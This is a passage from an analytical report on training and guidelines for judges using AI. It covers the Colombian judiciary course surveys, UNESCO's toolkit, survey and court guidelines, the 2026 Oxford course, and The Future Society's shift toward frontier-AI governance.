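The course in Colombia shows how much more two simple surveys can reveal, and also what their limits are. The Universidad de los Andes and the council that governs Colombia's courts taught it to 1,400 volunteers between January and May 2024. It offered 50 hours of instruction, around ten times as much as the atingi series, and 35 of those hours were live. In *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary*, Gutiérrez and Peralta (2025) report answers from 1,391 students at the start and 824 at the end.

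| Students' own reports | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least moderately familiar with AI | 37% | 85% |
| Use some AI tool for work | 34% | 56% |
| Use AI daily | 5% | 17% |

These are large changes, but more than 40% of the students did not answer the second survey, and those who got the least from the course may have been the most likely to skip it. Even if every student who did not reply was still unfamiliar with AI, about 700 of the 1,400, or 50%, would have been familiar with it at the end, which is still well above 37%. The missing answers therefore cannot explain the whole rise in familiarity.

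The figure for use at work is less robust to the same check. If none of the missing students used AI, the final share would be 33%, and there would be no increase. That assumption is extreme, because a third of the class used AI at the start. If the share among the missing students had stayed at 34%, the final share would be 47%.

A bigger difficulty is the lack of a comparison group. Chatbots were spreading quickly in early 2024, and some of these people would have started using them without the course. Gutiérrez and Peralta also could not match each person's answers across the two surveys. They note that the volunteers were slightly more likely to use AI than respondents to a separate survey of the country's court staff, probably because an interest in AI had led them to enrol.

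More use of AI is also not clearly a good result, because it could put more confidential case files at risk. Most of those who used AI relied on free versions, which may keep or share what people type into them. A better sign is that the share who said they verify and correct a chatbot's answers rose by 11 percentage points. But they had just spent 50 hours learning that they should check the output, so they knew which answer was expected. Finding out whether they do check would require observing them at work.

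### A test that would show an effect

A convincing test of the UNESCO course would need a comparison group and a task for the judges to complete. A national judicial school could invite judges to sign up, then draw lots to decide who takes the course now and who takes it six months later. Both groups would be volunteers, so enthusiasm could not explain a difference between them. The school should compare everybody it assigned to each group, including those who never finished. Otherwise it would compare the most diligent half of one group with the whole of the other.

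After the first group has finished, all the judges would work through the same invented case files. In one, a seller describes a document search tool as "99.4% accurate", and the judge writes down what else the court should ask for. In another, a tool has sorted 40 appeals and got six wrong. Graders who do not know which judges took the course would count how many judges asked for the share of relevant documents the tool had missed, and how many of the six errors each judge caught. They should also count the correct suggestions that judges rejected, since a course that only made people suspicious of AI would otherwise look like a success.

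This would not require many people. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 30% of untrained judges ask the right question about the search tool and that the course raises this to 45%. With about 165 judges in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The two groups together would be less than a tenth of the people who registered in 2022.

Repeating the exercise with new files after six months, before the second group starts, would show whether the learning lasted. Changes in real cases are harder to measure, because few judges will hear a dispute about AI in any given year. Everyday use of the court's own tools would provide more data. Brazil's courts, for example, must now log their use of AI, so a school there could compare how often trained and untrained staff overrule a tool's suggestions, and have a senior judge review a sample to see whether they were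 right.

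## How guidance for courts continued after the course

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eight months after UNESCO and The Future Society began teaching their online course for judges. Judges and lawyers soon started using chatbots at work, and some in the United States, South Africa and Brazil cited rulings that a chatbot had made up. UNESCO kept producing guidance for courts, mostly with other partners, while The Future Society moved towards work on the governance of the most capable AI models.

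### UNESCO's toolkit and survey

Stankovich and colleagues wrote the 212-page *Global Toolkit* for UNESCO in 2023. Its readers include judges, prosecutors, law schools and judicial training institutes. Much of it covers the human rights law and early rulings that a judge can apply to AI. Prateek Sibal explained UNESCO's reason for this focus at a May 2024 meeting, which Digital Watch transcribed. He said that most countries have no law on AI itself, but their judges can already use human rights law against a biased system.

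That partly answers Miailhe's worry that judges would spend years deciding cases about AI with few settled rules. It helps less with injuries caused by driverless cars, because human rights law does not determine whether the owner or the manufacturer pays.

At the same meeting, UNESCO released a survey on how judicial operators use AI, particularly chatbots. More than 560 people in 96 countries had answered it, mostly in late 2023, and 44% of them already used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work (UNESCO, 2024). That figure seems to include people who had used one only "sometimes", so the share who relied on AI routinely may be lower.

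Only 9% of respondents reported that their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training on AI. A year later, Tatevik Grigoryan of UNESCO put the share with training at 4%, according to Digital Watch's *Judiciary engagement* (2025). Both figures could be right if the other 5% had guidelines but no training.

The survey had fewer than six respondents per country on average, so it cannot describe any one country's courts. People who answer questions about AI also probably use it more than their colleagues do. The answers about how people used chatbots are more informative. Among chatbot users, 71% used free versions, 12% paid for their own subscription and only 16% had access through their organisation. The most common use was searching for case law, legislation and legal scholarship, where an invented ruling does the most damage.

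### The guidelines for judges and courts

In August 2024, UNESCO opened draft guidelines for AI in courts to public comment. Juan David Gutiérrez, the Colombian professor who had helped design and run the survey, wrote the first version. Twenty experts then contributed to the drafts, including Miriam Stankovich, one of the toolkit's main authors, and Amanda Leal, who worked on AI governance at The Future Society.

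UNESCO wants courts to assess a decision-support tool's likely effects on people's rights before adopting it, and to open that assessment to public consultation. The seller should agree to cooperate with audits. Once the tool is running, the court should publish how it works and who uses it, update that information at least once a year, and study the tool's effects on different groups. If the tool seems to be doing harm, the court should suspend it during an investigation.

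Judges may use AI output alongside other legal analysis, but they should not rely on it alone to decide a case or a procedural question that affects someone's rights. They should keep personal and confidential data out of outside chatbots, check the output, and disclose which tool and version they used. Parties should be able to contest a decision that AI supported. To do so, they need to know how the tool works, what information went into it, and how its output affected the decision.

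These rules would address Ferrari's complaint that nobody told the parties when VICTOR had handled their appeal. They also go further than Brazil's 2025 rules, which let courts choose whether to mention AI in a decision.

Under UNESCO's guidance, much of what people reported in the survey would have to stop. UNESCO advises against using general-purpose chatbots as search engines and says courts should ban or restrict any tool whose terms let the provider train its models on users' prompts. It notes that most free chatbots had such terms. But if a court bans free chatbots without paying for an alternative, its staff may keep using them and stop mentioning it.

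The draft gives less detail on accuracy. UNESCO wants courts to adopt accurate and reliable tools and to know their margin of error, but it sets no minimum for accuracy and doesn't explain how to measure it. A court that wanted to know how many deserving appeals VICTOR misses would have to work out its own sampling method. If a court does not assess its tools, UNESCO tells judges to pick ones that the provider or outside experts have tested, so a judge may end up relying on the seller's own tests.

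The courts with the least money will find all this hardest. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, told the 2024 meeting that AI is riskier across much of Africa precisely where it might help most. The data represent people there poorly, and they have fewer ways to challenge an unfair result.

Some of the technical advice has also dated. UNESCO warned in 2024 that general-purpose chatbots were unsuitable for mathematical tasks, which is no longer true of the best models. Its advice to use a chatbot only for material that users can evaluate themselves should last longer, because it does not depend on how good the model is. It may become more important as models improve, since people check less carefully when mistakes are rare.

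Leal's influence on UNESCO's draft is hard to trace. At the 2024 meeting she argued that the secrecy around tools like ChatGPT should itself be a red flag for judges, and that "deploying a black box is a choice" for which people are responsible. The draft tells courts to obtain information from developers about how they built and trained a model, but several other experts could have asked for the same thing. Leal also wanted courts to consider the poor working conditions of the people who label data for AI companies, which the draft does not mention.

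UNESCO had planned to publish the final guidelines in November 2024 but formally launched them a year later, at the Athens Roundtable in London. The final text has 15 principles, up from 13 in the draft, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025). Under the final guidelines, courts should periodically assess how their own members use AI, to find good practices and detect misuse, according to the law firm summary Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*. The draft had provided for regular checks of the AI systems but not of the staff who use them. Checks of staff could show whether civil servants really review VICTOR's suggestions.

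Legal Tech Monitor's *AI in the Courtroom* (2026) highlights three risks from the final guidelines: private companies that put profit before fairness may control the tools, biased outputs may subtly manipulate judges, and the public or legislators may press courts to adopt AI without proper safeguards. The draft guidelines did not discuss that pressure, which is a realistic concern in a country like Brazil, where a huge backlog makes any fast tool attractive.

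The programme for the Bar Human Rights Committee's *Seminar on ‘AI, Human Rights & The Rule of Law’*, a training day in London in June 2026, wrongly credits the guidelines with consultations "engaging more than 36,000 judicial actors". In May 2024, Tawfik Jelassi gave 36,000 as the number of people UNESCO had trained in over a decade of work with courts, mostly on subjects other than AI. Far fewer people can have helped to write the guidelines.

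UNESCO's guidelines are not binding. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes them as a reference point for national and local rules. According to the UNDP, the UN's development agency, 73% of the judicial operators in UNESCO's survey favoured mandatory regulation. Adel Maged, an Egyptian judge, argued in 2025 that courts should not have to handle AI evidence without legislation. In Egypt, a criminal conviction must rest on the judge's own belief in the defendant's guilt. Maged thinks that a judge who reaches a verdict with AI's help breaks that rule, and general guidelines cannot resolve such a conflict with a country's criminal procedure.

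Guidance can make rules easier to write. Paraguay's Supreme Court has adopted binding limits on AI with UNESCO's support, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*. The rules allow AI to assist people but not to replace their decisions, and courts must disclose when AI influences a judicial process.

### The course with Oxford

In June 2025 Grigoryan announced an updated online course for early 2026. This was probably the one that UNESCO launched around April 2026 with the University of Oxford's law faculty, Saïd Business School and Blavatnik School of Government. The course, "AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law", is free and has support from the European Union. Pingen (2026), in *Course on AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law*, names Ignacio Cofone and Philippa Webb of Oxford as the course's academic directors and the *Global Toolkit* as one of its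 sources.

| | 2022 course | 2026 course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main partner of UNESCO | The Future Society | University of Oxford |
| Format | Six modules over six weeks, later self-paced | Six modules, about 18 hours, self-paced |
| Languages at launch | Seven | English, with French and Spanish to follow |
| Emphasis | How courts adopt AI, bias, human rights, ethics | Decisions judges make about AI evidence and tools |

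The new course is probably three to four times as long as the atingi version of the old one, and its content has changed even more. In Oxford Faculty of Law's *Faculty of Law co-creates new online course*, Cofone explains that it focuses on choices judges face in practice, such as whether to accept AI-generated evidence and how far to trust a decision-support tool. Students work through scenarios with AI-generated evidence, drafting tools and risk scores. They also learn which safeguards to request before relying on AI and how to tell when a tool is making the decision rather than assisting with it.

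The new course is much closer to the practical training that Miailhe had in mind when he called the 2022 course a first step. It also covers overreliance on automated systems, which the published outline of the earlier course did not mention. However, the new course launched only in English, so its audience is smaller at the start.

Neither the law faculty nor Pingen lists The Future Society as a partner. The organisers of the June 2026 training day in London do not list it either, although they based the day on UNESCO's programme and worked with seven other organisations.

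### The manifestos of 2021 and 2022

The Future Society had interests beyond courts well before ChatGPT. In 2021 it launched the Transatlantic Reflection Group. Its founders were Economou; Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission; and Konstantinos Karachalios, who ran IEEE's standards association. The group published *A Manifesto in Defense of Democracy and the Rule of Law* that June, nine months before teaching began on the online course.

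The manifesto opposes the power of large technology companies, which it calls "private corporate hegemons". Its 13 contributors, who took part in a personal capacity, included the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, Mireille Hildebrandt, and Bruce Hedin from the TREC exercise. They argued that a few companies had used their economic power to escape independent oversight, and that governments were too slow and too dependent on information from the companies to control them. As a remedy, they proposed "countervailing power", meaning regulators, universities, unions, the press and citizens strong enough to check the companies.

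They made 17 demands, including that competition authorities act earlier against dominant firms that buy up new rivals and that the companies profiting most from the digital economy pay more tax. They wanted regulators to be able to inspect a company's algorithms and databases even if the company claims secrecy. They also called for regular open benchmarks for AI and a treaty on autonomous decision-making systems, especially in the military.

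The group hardly mentioned judges. It asked for due process and the presumption of innocence, but the new skills it called for were for supervisory authorities. It also argued that lawmakers should write laws in open language, without technical buzzwords, so that people can reinterpret them as technology changes. Lawmakers would then not have to try to amend laws as often as developers update software. Judges do much of that reinterpreting, so the argument adds to the case for training them. It may also explain why UNESCO's advice about checking a chatbot's output remains more useful than its warning about mathematics.

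A second manifesto followed in Rome on 10 October 2022, and The Future Society had a larger part in it. Miailhe coordinated it with Nemitz and Francesco Lapenta of John Cabot University, and Niki Iliadis and Samuel Curtis of The Future Society were among the supporting editors. John Cabot University's *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists ten recommendations. The group now wanted governments to prohibit uses of AI that violate fundamental rights and to sanction companies and their executives for breaking the law. It also wanted the public interest to override intellectual property claims. In a case like Loomis's, that could let the defence examine a risk tool that the seller regards as a trade secret.

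The group also called for stronger institutions to enforce the law, which could include courts, and for a transatlantic observatory to collect reports of AI incidents. Prohibitions and incident reports were the main subjects of the Athens Roundtable three years later, although the risks under discussion had changed.

### The Athens Roundtable from 2022 to 2025

The group presented its second manifesto at the fourth Athens Roundtable, held over two four-hour half-days on 1 and 2 December 2022. The programme had one session specifically on judges, which lasted 15 minutes near the end of the second day. Sibal, Ferrari and Lilian Itemba, a judge of the High Court of Tanzania, were to discuss how judges saw the governance of AI, why they needed training and what the organisers had learned from the online course. The first Roundtable, in 2019, had spent its whole opening hour on how courts and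 lawyers used AI.

At the 2022 conference, a panel on the EU's planned AI Act and a panel on future AI capabilities and how the law should treat general-purpose AI each had 55 minutes. Speakers on the second panel included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. ChatGPT came out only the day before the conference opened, so its release cannot explain why the organisers gave general-purpose AI so much time.

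In 2023 the Roundtable moved to George Washington University in Washington, D.C., and five members of the US Congress took part. They discussed data security, deepfakes in elections, and how to regulate AI without repeating their failure to control social media companies (GW Today, *Athens Roundtable on AI and Rule of Law Spotlights Ethical, Legislative Issues*, 2023), all of which are questions for lawmakers. The theme for 2024 was accountability in AI governance (Iliadis, *A collective effort for accountability in AI governance*, 2024).

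By December 2025 the subject was mostly frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The Future Society advertised sessions on what these models can do, protecting children, differences between countries' policies, and preventing major crises. None was about courts, although Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, was listed as a speaker.

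The afternoon had two closed discussions. One was about "red lines", limits that no developer or government should cross. In 2022 the manifesto group had wanted to prohibit uses of AI that violate human rights. In London the participants discussed chemical, biological and nuclear threats, autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, AI control of critical infrastructure and large-scale manipulation. The other discussion, on serious incidents, covered shared reporting, early warnings and ways to inform regulators. Participants connected the two topics because incident reports can show that an AI system is approaching a red line or that a new one is needed.

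UNESCO launched its court guidelines at this same conference, but The Future Society's published highlights from the day do not mention the launch. The Roundtable still covered courts, though through UNESCO's work rather than The Future Society's.

### Why The Future Society moved away from courts

The Future Society may have stopped working on courts to focus on risks it considered more urgent, or it may have been able to stop because UNESCO had taken over the training. Neither organisation appears to have announced such a decision, so any explanation has to be inferred from the order of events.

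The order of events suggests that the wider agenda came first. The Future Society was supporting manifestos about corporate power in 2021, while the course was still in preparation, and spent far more time on general-purpose AI than on judges at the 2022 Roundtable. UNESCO's toolkit, survey and guidelines all came later, so they cannot have caused the change, but they would have made it easier to continue. UNESCO had been training judges for years before the two organisations met, so it was well placed to carry on without The Future Society.

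Leal came closest to a direct statement in May 2024, when she said that The Future Society still had a stream of work on AI and the rule of law, through which it had partnered with UNESCO, but that most of its work was on AI governance policy, "now with a focus on general purpose AI and generative AI". She was describing a change of priorities and did not connect it with UNESCO's work. The Future Society reports that a central theme of the 2025 Roundtable was that AI risks are growing faster than anyone's ability to respond to them. This fits the explanation that urgency drove the change, but the Roundtable took place well after the change, so it is weak evidence of the original motive.

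UNESCO continued the training and wrote the guidance, but it did not take on the shared tests of legal AI tools that The Future Society had also wanted. In the 2024 draft, UNESCO called for certification protocols to verify that courts' tools are accurate, but did not provide any.

The Future Society still works on how buyers can check sellers' claims, including claims about AI-enabled weapons. In a policy brief on such weapons in Africa, its researcher George Gor and Kofi Yeboah of Mozilla examine how governments could use procurement rules and regional verification to test what suppliers tell them.
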